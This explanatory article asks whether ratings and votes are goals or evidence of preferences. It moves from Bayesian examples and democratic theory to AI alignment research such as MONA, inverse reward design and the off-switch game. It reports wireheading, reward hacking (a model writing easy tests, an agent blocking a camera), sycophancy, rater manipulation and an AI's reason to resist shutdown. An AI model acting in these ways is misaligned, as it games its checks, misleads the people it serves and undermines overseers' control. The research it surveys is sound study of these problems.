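# Vote counts and ratings: evidence of what people want, or the goal itself

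## Two ways to use a vote count or rating

Systems that serve people rarely observe what those people want. Instead, they receive numbers such as vote counts, star ratings, thumbs-up clicks, and minutes watched. A designer can have the system choose whatever it expects to produce the highest number, or have it treat the number as imperfect evidence of what people want and act on what it infers. Designers of recommendation feeds and chat models face this choice, and political theorists debate a related question, whether a majority vote settles what to do or is only evidence about it.

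An assistant might pick a film for a household every Friday, with someone pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down when it ends. Records from other households show that comedies get many thumbs-ups, even from people who would have preferred something else, because people are in a good mood when the button appears. Documentaries get fewer, even from people who are glad they watched. If the assistant's goal is to get thumbs-ups, it should keep choosing comedies. If it instead treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what this household wants, it has to work out how strong that evidence is after a comedy. The evidence may be weak, and a documentary may be the better pick.

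The thumbs-up here is an *indicator*, an observable number that people take to reflect what someone wants. The household's *latent preference* is what it does want, which the assistant has to infer because nobody can see it directly. *Target use* means choosing the action that the system expects to make the indicator as high as possible. *Evidence use* means updating beliefs about the latent preference from the indicator, then choosing the action that the system expects to satisfy that preference best.

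### From a rating to a belief about preferences

Inferring what people want from their votes or ratings requires an *observation model*, which statisticians call the likelihood. It gives the assumed probability of each vote or rating, given each possible latent preference and the circumstances. Inference also requires a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible preference before the vote or rating comes in. Bayes' rule combines the two to produce the *posterior*, the probability of each preference after the vote or rating.

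Suppose the household wants either comedies or documentaries, with a prior probability of 60 per cent that it wants documentaries. The table gives invented figures for how often each kind of household would press thumbs-up and how satisfied it would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Film shown | Chance of thumbs-up if the household wants comedies | Chance of thumbs-up if it wants documentaries | Satisfaction if it wants comedies | Satisfaction if it wants documentaries |
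|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 90% | 60% | 8 | 3 |
| Documentary | 20% | 70% | 4 | 9 |

On Friday the assistant shows a comedy and gets a thumbs-up. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that rating, then rescales the products to sum to one. The products are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for documentaries and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for comedies, so the posterior is 50 per cent each. The thumbs-up moves the estimate by only ten points because a household that wants documentaries would probably have given one too. A thumbs-down would have moved it further, to 86 per cent for documentaries (the products are 0.24 and 0.04).

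Published observation models take the same form but specify the probabilities more carefully. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) studies how to pick the best items from a pool. Each item *i* has a latent utility θᵢ and receives a positive rating with probability Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the threshold for a good item, β₀ measures how accurate the ratings are, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. An item at the threshold gets a positive rating half the time, and an item far above it almost always does. The noise includes both evaluators' errors in judging items and uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

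People also differ in how good an item must be to get a given score from them, so the same score means different things from different people. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) considers raters who agree completely about which items are better but have different, unknown cut-offs for each score. Even then, a system has to ask each new rater questions to find their cut-offs before it can learn much about the items.

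Sometimes there is no preference behind a rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to tune chat models to people's judgements. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that some give nearly random answers when asked the same question months later. Working with two datasets of ratings of the kind used for chat models, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. An observation model can account for raters who answer without an opinion, but only if its designer includes them.

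### The two decision rules

Both uses can draw on the same beliefs. Target use needs a forecast of ratings, and a good forecast takes in everything the system has learned about the household. The rules differ in the quantity they maximise:

- **Target use:** pick the action *a* with the highest expected rating, Σ *P*(*r* | *a*, data) × *r*, summed over the possible ratings *r*.
- **Evidence use:** pick the action *a* with the highest expected satisfaction, Σ *P*(*u* | data) × *u*(*a*), summed over the possible preferences *u*, where *u*(*a*) is how well the action satisfies preference *u*.

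With the posterior at 50 per cent each, another comedy has a 75 per cent chance of a thumbs-up and a documentary has a 45 per cent chance, so target use picks the comedy. Expected satisfaction is 5.5 for the comedy and 6.5 for the documentary, so evidence use picks the documentary. Evidence use still responds to ratings. If the household had watched three comedies and given them all a thumbs-up, with each click depending only on what it wants, the probability that it wants documentaries would have dropped to about 31 per cent, and evidence use would also have picked a comedy.

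Large platforms have built systems that treat user behaviour as evidence of what people want. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) observe that a Twitter user may reply to a post out of anger, or click on it just to find out what it is. Their system scores a post by the probability that the user values it, given everything the user did with it. In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. The model could also account for combinations of behaviour, which the usual weighted sum of clicks, replies and shares cannot.

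Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, did something similar for YouTube Shorts. Watch time is hard to interpret there because thirty seconds means something different for a forty-second video than for a three-minute one, and using the fraction watched instead favours short videos. One part of their model predicts feedback from only the video's length, the user's habits and the session. A separate part accounts for what remains, and the platform ranks videos largely by a score computed from that remainder. In live tests the model raised a primary measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent.

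The enjoyment measure is an indicator too. The test shows that inferring a latent value can improve a number the platform cares about, but how much better off the viewers were depends on how well that measure tracks what they want. For this reason, Milli and colleagues chose to assess their own model qualitatively rather than by engagement figures.

The same split appears in discussions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward signal. In a 2026 forum comment, the user paul dfr distinguished a "constitutive" reading of that signal, in which the reward is the thing the agent optimises, from an "evidential" reading, in which the agent uses the reward as evidence to update its estimates of some further value. On the constitutive reading, the film assistant succeeds by getting a thumbs-up, whereas on the evidential reading it succeeds by giving the viewer a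 good evening, and the thumbs-up is evidence that it did.

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends the evidential reading for human and animal minds by comparing reward with sight. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Both readings concern what an agent is trying to achieve. A program trained on a reward signal may pursue the signal, the value behind it, or something else, depending on how the training goes.

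### When the rules agree

The film assistant's two rules produce different results because comedies get clicks out of proportion to the satisfaction they bring. If clicks were proportional to satisfaction, the rules would produce the same results. paul dfr describes standard reinforcement learning as the special case of the evidential reading in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it.

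In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an agent that uses reward as evidence can score every action exactly as a reward maximiser does. In their model, an agent acts, the world ends up in some state *s*, and a person with an unknown utility function *u* responds with a reward *r*. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of *r*. A value learner uses *r* to update a prior over utility functions and maximises the expected value of *u*(*s*). Under each utility function, the value learner assigns probability 1 to the reward equal to *u*(*s*). Once it receives *r*, only the functions for which *u*(*s*) = *r* remain possible. The expected value of *u*(*s*) therefore equals the expected value of *r* for every action.

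The proof depends on what the agent assumes, which may be false. If someone has altered the sensor so that it always reports the top reward, a value learner that still treats the reward as exact will rate the altered state as highly as the reward maximiser does. Agreement between the two rules is harmless when the indicator is accurate, but if the system only assumes that it is accurate, using the indicator as evidence has the same faults as using it as the target.

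The two rules can also agree without every rating being accurate. Suppose ratings scatter, but for every film and every kind of household they average out to the true satisfaction. Then the expected rating equals the expected satisfaction, and both rules pick the same film. De Font-Reaulx gives a matching condition for learning over time. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts an estimate of value towards each new reward, can still reach the right values from a noisy signal if the signal is right on average in each situation. It fails when the signal is systematically wrong, as when the goal is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Collecting more ratings averages out scatter but doesn't correct a bias that the observation model leaves out.

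### Manipulation by the system and by raters

*System manipulation* is any action by the system that changes its ratings without better serving the people who give them. The film assistant might ask for a rating straight after the funniest scene, or show a high predicted score beside the button. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports experiments in which users of a recommender tended to rate towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate, although they could also detect systems that manipulated predictions.

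A more capable system could bypass the raters. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one modifies its own sensors to report the maximum reward, which is called wireheading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the point to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Taking control of the reward button is a better way for AIXI to collect reward than working out what the person in charge of the button wants.

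*Rater manipulation* is casting votes or ratings to change the result instead of to report one's view. A teenager does this on a small scale by giving every documentary a thumbs-down, including the ones they enjoyed, to get more comedies. A seller who buys five-star reviews does it on a larger scale. Changing what the system maximises does not by itself remove the motive. Even if the system treats ratings as evidence of what people want instead of maximising them directly, anyone who can shift its estimate with a false rating has a reason to try. The two kinds of manipulation can also compound each other. *Is seeing believing?* raises the possibility that outsiders who inflate a displayed prediction will also raise honest users' ratings.

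### The positions and what divides them

Some people think the count or rating should be the goal, because it is public and a system's performance on it is easy to check. Others think the system should infer preferences from the number and stay uncertain about them. A third view is that the two uses differ less than they appear to, because inference moves the difficulty into the model, where somebody still has to choose the prior, the observation model and the satisfaction scale. The disagreement depends partly on how often the two uses lead to different choices in practice. It also depends on whether inference removes a system's incentive to influence its own ratings, whether it still works when raters try to game it, and whether anyone can estimate the link between behaviour and preference well enough to rely on it. A further problem with groups is that a single count may come from people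 who want different things.

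## The case for making the count or rating the goal

### Votes that settle a question

Suppose a town holds a referendum on building a bypass and rejects it by 5,200 votes to 4,800. An official knows from surveys that supporters were more likely to stay at home, and her statistical model gives an 80 per cent probability that most residents want the bypass. If the vote is only evidence of what people want, she should act on that estimate and perhaps start building. Most people would say she had no right to, even if they trusted her model, because the town voted to decide the question and she would be deciding it again by herself.

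This reaction reflects what philosophers call proceduralism, the view that a vote can bind people because the procedure was fair, whatever the merits of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Peter Singer's version. When people disagree about how to run their shared life, anyone who insists on their own way is in a sense claiming to be dictator. They can't all have their way, so voting offers a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount and keeps an equal say. An official who overrides the count because of a theory about what voters meant takes more than an equal say.

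She might answer that her estimate is better than the raw count. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that knowing better gives someone the right to decide. He grants that she may be correct, but asks, "what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise.

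A perfect estimate would not fully answer the complaint either. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between people's well-being and their agency. She argues that respecting people's ability to form and pursue their own goals means letting them take part in evaluating the options. An official who inferred the town's preferences without error would give residents what they wanted but still leave them out of the decision.

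But fairness alone cannot explain why the result of a vote is binding. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997), Estlund points out that nothing is fairer than tossing a coin. The town could even debate the bypass and then pick at random among the options that anyone still supported, so that unpopular options had the same chance as popular ones. Few people would feel much duty to obey a law chosen that way. If a vote deserves more respect than a coin toss, a natural explanation is that votes carry some information about which option is better.

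Estlund does not hand the decision back to the official, although his argument sounds like a concession to using votes as evidence. On his theory, *epistemic proceduralism*, a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that does better than chance at getting things right and is the most accurate of those that all reasonable citizens could accept. The last condition rules out government by experts, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

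His model is the jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent still has a duty not to release him. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to convict the guilty, and a random verdict would have little force. But the duty does not lapse whenever a jury is wrong, because then every jailer would have to retry every case. Accuracy is a reason to adopt the procedure, but once the procedure has been followed, its result stands.

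Estlund contrasts this with Rousseau's view that a vote's authority comes entirely from its result being correct. On that view, a voter who loses a properly conducted vote must conclude that she was mistaken. Estlund asks her to obey the result but doesn't ask her to change her mind. Likewise, the official can keep believing her 80 per cent estimate, publish it and campaign for a second referendum, but she can't build the road.

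It is harder to explain why anyone should owe this obedience, since most people never agreed to their government's authority. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse consent when asked, the authority exists as though they had consented. He calls this normative consent. He only sketches the argument, though much of his case depends on it.

Instrumentalists reject the whole approach because they hold that only the quality of the results can justify giving some people power over others. The same dispute arises in the debate over whether judges should be able to strike down laws. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that reasons of process are "quite one-sided" against the judges. *In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that anyone committed to individual rights must also ask whether better outcomes would outweigh the loss in procedure. Peter objects from the opposite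 side that Estlund still measures procedures against a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. This makes lasting disagreement look like somebody's error, when it may be how a society learns. William Riker went further and denied that voting could reveal a coherent popular will at all.

A vote's authority has limits. Thomas Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, derives both the authority and the limits from one principle, that people should be able to see that others treat them as equals. Giving everyone an equal say puts that principle into practice, and a majority that voted to take away a minority's basic rights would violate it. But within those limits, the chance of a somewhat better result does not entitle one official to replace a decision the town has already made.

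Proceduralism supports obeying a vote count, but not every use of the count as a target. Once the votes are in, choosing the option with the most votes is the same as obeying the result. But before a vote, an official who wanted the largest possible majority might spend public money on winning people over. Nothing in proceduralism recommends that, and it would damage the fairness that gives the vote its authority.

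The case for making the total the goal is much weaker for star ratings than for votes. Someone who gives a film four stars is reporting how much they liked it. They haven't agreed that the stars should decide what anyone watches next, and they may not know how the platform uses them. Raters also don't have an equal say, since someone who rates fifty films adds fifty times as much to the totals as someone who rates one. A system that interprets the stars is therefore not overriding a decision the raters made.

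If the household votes on Friday's film and a comedy wins, the film assistant should play the comedy, even if it estimates that they would prefer another film. A thumbs-up when the film ends doesn't settle what the assistant should play the following Friday. Whether a count should decide the question depends on whether people voted with the understanding that it would.

### Counts that people can check

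Defenders of counts also value them because people can check them. After the referendum, both campaigns can watch the counting and demand a recount. To check the official's 80 per cent, they would have to go through her survey weights and her assumptions about who stayed at home, and many residents could not follow the argument. Thomas Christiano's principle gives some moral weight to being able to check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, people have biased and fallible views of one another's interests, so a decision must both treat them as equals and let them see that it does. A count helps them see this because everyone can understand one vote each.

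The film example shows how much an inference can depend on a number that outsiders can't see. The assistant switched to a documentary after the household gave a comedy a thumbs-up, because its designer had assumed that documentary-loving households approve of comedies 60 per cent of the time. With a figure of 30 per cent, the same thumbs-up would have lowered the probability that the household wants documentaries from 60 to 33 per cent. The assistant would then have chosen another comedy, with an expected satisfaction of 6.3, against 5.7 for a documentary. The household sees only that it approved of a comedy and got a documentary, so it can't tell whether the designer estimated the 60 per cent carefully or wanted to promote documentaries.

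When the rating is the goal, anyone with the records can compare a model's forecasts with the ratings that come in. Estimates of a latent preference cannot be checked this way, because there is no record of the preference itself. The usual reply is that both approaches involve modelling, which is true but does not remove this difference.

People can check that the votes were counted correctly, but a correct count may not show what they want. An auditor could confirm every thumbs-up the assistant received, and the household could still be watching comedies it didn't much want. The count also depends on the designer's choices, such as when the button appears and whether the screen offers two options or five. A designer who infers preferences instead can publish the model so that others can rerun it with different assumptions. Counts are then still easier for the household to check, but their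 advantage is smaller, especially for specialists.

Auditability is therefore a good reason to publish the raw count beside whatever a system infers from it, and to make the system's owner explain any departure from it. It is a weaker reason to maximise the count. For example, a hospital can publish its waiting times without making short waits its only aim.

### Whether a reward can express every goal

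A more ambitious argument, from reinforcement learning, is that maximising a number need not leave anything out. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If this is true, a system that maximises the right signal needs no separate notion of what people want.

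*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable reward exists for a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and of gambles between histories.

Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The ranking must compare every pair of options, though it may rank them as equal (completeness). If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C (transitivity). If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and any third option C must be better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity).

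Those four are enough to give every history a utility *u*. The reward for a step could then simply be the rise in utility that the step brings, but working that out might take a memory of everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. The utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* then takes the form

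*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and γ(*t*), a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on what follows. A step can make the future matter less, but it can't reverse the ranking of possible futures.

Ordinary wishes can break that rule. If a household wants a documentary after a comedy and a comedy after a documentary, which kind of film it prefers second depends on which it watched first. Bowling and colleagues discuss this kind of goal. The problem can be fixed by adding more information to the description of each step, in this case the previous film, so that the reward can depend on both films.

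Goals with hard limits are a bigger problem for the reward hypothesis. Suppose a driverless taxi should arrive as early as possible while keeping its average energy use within 10 units. Plan A takes 30 minutes and uses 8 units, and plan B takes 20 minutes and uses 12. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between A and plan C, or between B and plan C, where C takes 40 minutes and uses 4 units. Both gambles average less than 10 units, and the one with B is faster on average, so the preference has flipped. That violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also violate continuity. Anyone who thinks such a goal is sensible has a reason to reject the reward hypothesis.

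Bowling and colleagues extend the result from an agent pursuing its own preferences to a designer who wants something from a separate agent and may see things that the agent doesn't. The reward depends on the designer's observations, and the designer sends it to the agent with any discounting already applied. Under the same five conditions, a suitable reward exists for the designer's goal too. In the film example, the household would send the assistant a number that reflected how good the evening had been, including everything the assistant could not observe, and the assistant could simply maximise that number.

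But the household sends a thumbs-up, and the proof shows only that a suitable reward exists, not that it is the rating a company already collects. The rating would have to match that reward in everything except its unit of measurement, so putting the films in the right order is not enough. The thumbs-ups in the film example give the right order, since comedy lovers click more often for comedies and documentary lovers for documentaries. Yet a gap of ten percentage points in clicks corresponds to 6 points of satisfaction in a documentary household and about 0.6 in a comedy household. An assistant that doesn't know which kind of household it is serving will go wrong by averaging the clicks.

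For goals that meet the conditions, the reward hypothesis is a good answer to the objection that a number could never express what people want. But it gives little support for making an actual rating the goal. Constructing the right reward requires a full ranking of the outcomes, which is what people who treat ratings as evidence are trying to infer.

### Acting on predicted approval

A more careful kind of target use changes which rating the system maximises. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher unrelated to the argument about equality above, proposed it in an essay that appears on the website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. His agent works as follows:

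1. It lists the actions open to it now.
2. For each action, it predicts the rating that a particular person, the overseer, would give after considering that action at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
4. Now and then the overseer really does rate an action, perhaps one that the agent did not take, and the agent uses the answer to improve its predictions.

Suppose the film assistant can either recommend a documentary or spend the evening flattering the household, which would add two points to every rating the household gives from then on. After some thought, the household would rate the documentary 7 and the flattery 4. A system that maximises its future ratings may well choose flattery, because two extra points every Friday soon make up for one low rating. The approval-directed assistant compares only the 7 and the 4, without counting the later extra points,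 so it recommends the documentary.

The agent can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer, who should rate an action more highly if she expects better results from it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) explains the appeal with the example of a plan to brainwash the overseer. She would approve of the plan afterwards, but the agent goes by what she thinks of it beforehand, when she would hate it. Scoring plans by the current rating rule is a similar way to stop an agent from rewriting that rule.

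*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. The method drops the later rewards and adds an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this score without seeing the action's outcome. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, agents could again learn to set up high scores for themselves over several steps.

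In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on high-quality tests it had not written. When trained with MONA, another training method, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In a simple grid world where the reward depended on a camera, ordinary training taught an agent to block the camera and then score twice, but MONA did not.

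Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent, though it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, still has an incentive to control the rating of its present action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. They accept that the method can't cure sycophancy, in which a chat model tells users what they want to hear, because a single flattering answer earns approval at once. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that looking only one step ahead does not stop a system from influencing people, and that it can be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. If a company keeps retraining a recommender on long-term measures, the recommender's effective horizon may be as long as the longest of them.

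Relying on an overseer's approval can also limit an agent's performance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of the program's moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training based on an overseer's approval would have given an agent no incentive to learn that move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They see it as an option for much more capable systems, where a strategy that no human understands could be brilliant or disastrous.

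Byrnes raises a more basic difficulty. A person considers millions of plans a year in ordinary life, and no overseer could rate that many for a machine. The agent therefore needs a learned model of the overseer, and the model's ratings may differ from the ones she would give. Like her, the model can't judge a plan that relies on physics she has never heard of. Byrnes still thinks the idea is worth rescuing, partly because people seem to do something like it when they stay honest out of regard for someone they admire, but he doesn't claim to know how to build it.

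If the goal is the overseer's considered ratings instead of the ratings she actually gives, the agent again has to rely on inference. She never gives most of the considered ratings, so the agent has to estimate them from the ratings she does give, with some assumption about how a quick click relates to a considered judgement. Much of the advantage in auditability is also lost, because nobody can recount ratings that were never given.

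In the online discussion *learn policies or goals*, a defender of approval-direction argues that researchers who design algorithms to infer goals from behaviour must already have some standard for telling good designs from bad ones. The defender proposes making that standard explicit and judging an algorithm by whether it leads the system to actions people approve of. An approval-directed agent could then infer preferences where that helped it find such actions, and use another method where it didn't.

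## The case for inferring preferences from the count or rating

An approval-directed agent has to estimate what its overseer would think. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues make inference the starting point. They want a machine's one fixed aim to be doing well by the person it serves, and they want it to start without knowing what that involves. The machine would then use a rating only as evidence of what the person wants.

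The argument for inferring preferences begins with how badly people state their aims. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgetting that this would include his food. A robot vacuum rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A designer can patch faults like these as they appear, but a system that treats the stated number as the goal itself has no reason to allow for faults that nobody has noticed yet.

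### A goal that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a game between a human and a robot. It runs as follows:

1. The human knows θ, a set of numbers that describes her preferences. The robot has only a prior over θ.
2. In each round both players see the state of the world, *s*, and each chooses an action.
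3. Both earn the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ is the human's action and *a*ᴿ the robot's. Each sees what the other did, and the next round begins.

In the film example, θ is what the household wants, and pressing thumbs-up is one of the human's actions. The reward depends on how good the evening was, so a thumbs-up given in a passing good mood adds nothing to the assistant's reward. The click is only evidence about θ, like everything else the household does, such as turning a film off halfway or looking up the director's other work.

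An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers people's goals from their behaviour, but it assumes that they act as they would if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why this loses information with an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

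Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes she chose this way learns only that θ is above a half. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own two items. But a robot that expects people to signal their preferences through their choices can tell that she is nearly indifferent, so it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

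People who know that a system learns from their ratings have a reason to use those ratings to teach it. A household might give a decent comedy a thumbs-down because it has seen enough comedies that month. An observation model that treats every rating as a report of enjoyment will wrongly imply that the household disliked the film. A better model would account for ratings meant to change future recommendations.

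The robot's best strategy depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to store the whole history. Finding that strategy still takes a lot of computation, because the robot must plan for everything it might learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor. They also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, which matters for learning from real clicks.

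### The stated reward as an observation

A designer who tells a system to maximise thumbs-ups also gives it evidence about what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should interpret a stated reward based on the situations the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects Rob to encounter only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't consider lava. When Rob does encounter lava, it will drive into the lava if it takes her reward function literally and the shortest route goes that way.

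The alternative is for Rob to work out which preferences would have led Alice to write that reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is likely to write a given function to the extent that it produces behaviour she would truly like in the setting she has in mind. As a formula:

*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp( β · E[ *w*\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | *w̃*, *M̃*) ] )

Here *w̃* is the set of weights Alice wrote down, and *w*\* is the set that matches what she wants. *M̃* is the setting she had in mind, without lava. A route through it is ξ, and φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as how many cells of dirt and grass it crosses. The term π gives the routes a robot would take there if it followed *w̃*. The expectation is therefore the average true value of what a robot would do there under her reward function. The number β measures how good a designer she is. At zero, she picks weights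 at random, so they carry no information. When β is high, she almost always picks weights that work well.

Bayes' rule turns this observation model into a posterior over what Alice wants:

*P*(*w*\* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ [ exp(β *w*\*ᵀφ̃) / *Z̃*(*w*\*) ] × *P*(*w*\*)

Here φ̃ is the average list of features that *w̃* produces in *M̃*, and *P*(*w*\*) is the prior. *Z̃*(*w*\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops the inference from favouring preferences under which every route would have scored well.

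Lava never appears in *M̃*, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice wrote, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and *Z̃*. Rob learns a good deal about dirt and grass from the reward function, but if the prior treats the weights as independent, his belief about lava does not change. This is right, because Alice's choice could not have depended on the lava weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said it. An omission is informative when the speaker had considered the alternative, but Alice had not considered lava.

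Rob may still cross the lava even if it accounts for its uncertainty about the lava's value. Suppose crossing one lava cell saves four steps worth 1 point each, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. Crossing gains 4 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected satisfaction crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a cautious rule, under which Rob compares the worst case for each route. Crossing could lose a net 6 points and going round loses none, so Rob goes round. Some of the safety in their results therefore comes from inference, and some comes from a decision rule that is more cautious than using the evidence requires.

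The tests used small grid worlds. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. In one version, Rob had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time one set read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava, while one that used inference went to targets on which both sets agreed. In a harder version, Rob had no lava detector, only 50 raw readings for each cell. The method still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a direct function of those readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

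The designer of the film assistant is in Alice's position. Suppose she chose thumbs-ups as the reward after trials with ordinary films, in which more thumbs-ups went with better evenings. Her choice is good evidence of what she wants when the films are ordinary. But if the assistant had no way in the trials to ask for a rating straight after the funniest scene, her choice is no evidence that she wants the extra thumbs-ups it could get by doing so.

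The grid worlds are simple, and the researchers knew the true reward because they had written it. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to what the designer wants, and its model of the designer's mistakes leaves out systematic bias. Under the worst-case rule, a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it will avoid an unexpected pot of gold along with the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to do better by using their uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

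### What a system does with its uncertainty

The film assistant example shows how uncertainty about preferences changes what a system does. If the assistant starts with a 60 per cent probability that the household wants documentaries, a thumbs-up for a documentary raises it to 84 per cent, a much larger shift than the ten points after the comedy. A guest's random click is equally likely under either preference, so it should not change the estimate. The assistant needs no separate rule for discounting weak sources, as long as its observation model accounts for who is clicking and when.

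The same figures show when more information is worth having. A documentary is the better choice whenever the probability that the household wants documentaries is above 40 per cent. The current estimate is 60 per cent, and neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down for a comedy would lower it to 40, so there is no point in showing a comedy just to see how the household rates it. A thumbs-down for a documentary, however, would lower the estimate to 36 per cent, and the assistant would switch to comedies.

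Asking can be better than waiting for clicks. With the estimate at 50 per cent, a documentary is the best guess, with an expected satisfaction of 6.5. If the household would answer a direct question truthfully, the assistant could choose the right film every time and expect 8.5. It should ask if the annoyance would reduce satisfaction by less than 2 points. With the estimate at 97 per cent, the answer would add only 0.12 points, and the assistant should play the documentary without asking. A system that maximises ratings may also ask questions, but only when the answers help it raise ratings.

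Uncertainty is also a reason to avoid irreversible acts. Suppose the assistant could free disk space by permanently deleting every comedy, and it expects to learn next week what the household wants. It can expect 6.5 points each Friday if it deletes them now, or 8.5 once it knows if it waits. Ordinary expected value alone justifies waiting, because the assistant will soon have better information. Rob needed the worst-case rule because no more information would arrive before the robot reached the lava.

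Sometimes the best response is to let the person decide. A system can do this by proposing an action and letting the person veto it, which also gives the system information about what the person wants.

### The off switch and the hotel

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0 to the human, and the action is worth *U*, which the robot does not know.

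*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of the game, in which Rob, now a personal assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If Rob proposes the hotel, Alice approves when the booking is worth at least 0 to her. This happens 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. In the other 40 per cent of cases she refuses and gets 0, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Without her veto, the expected value would be 8 lower, because the bookings she would refuse are worth −20 on average and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

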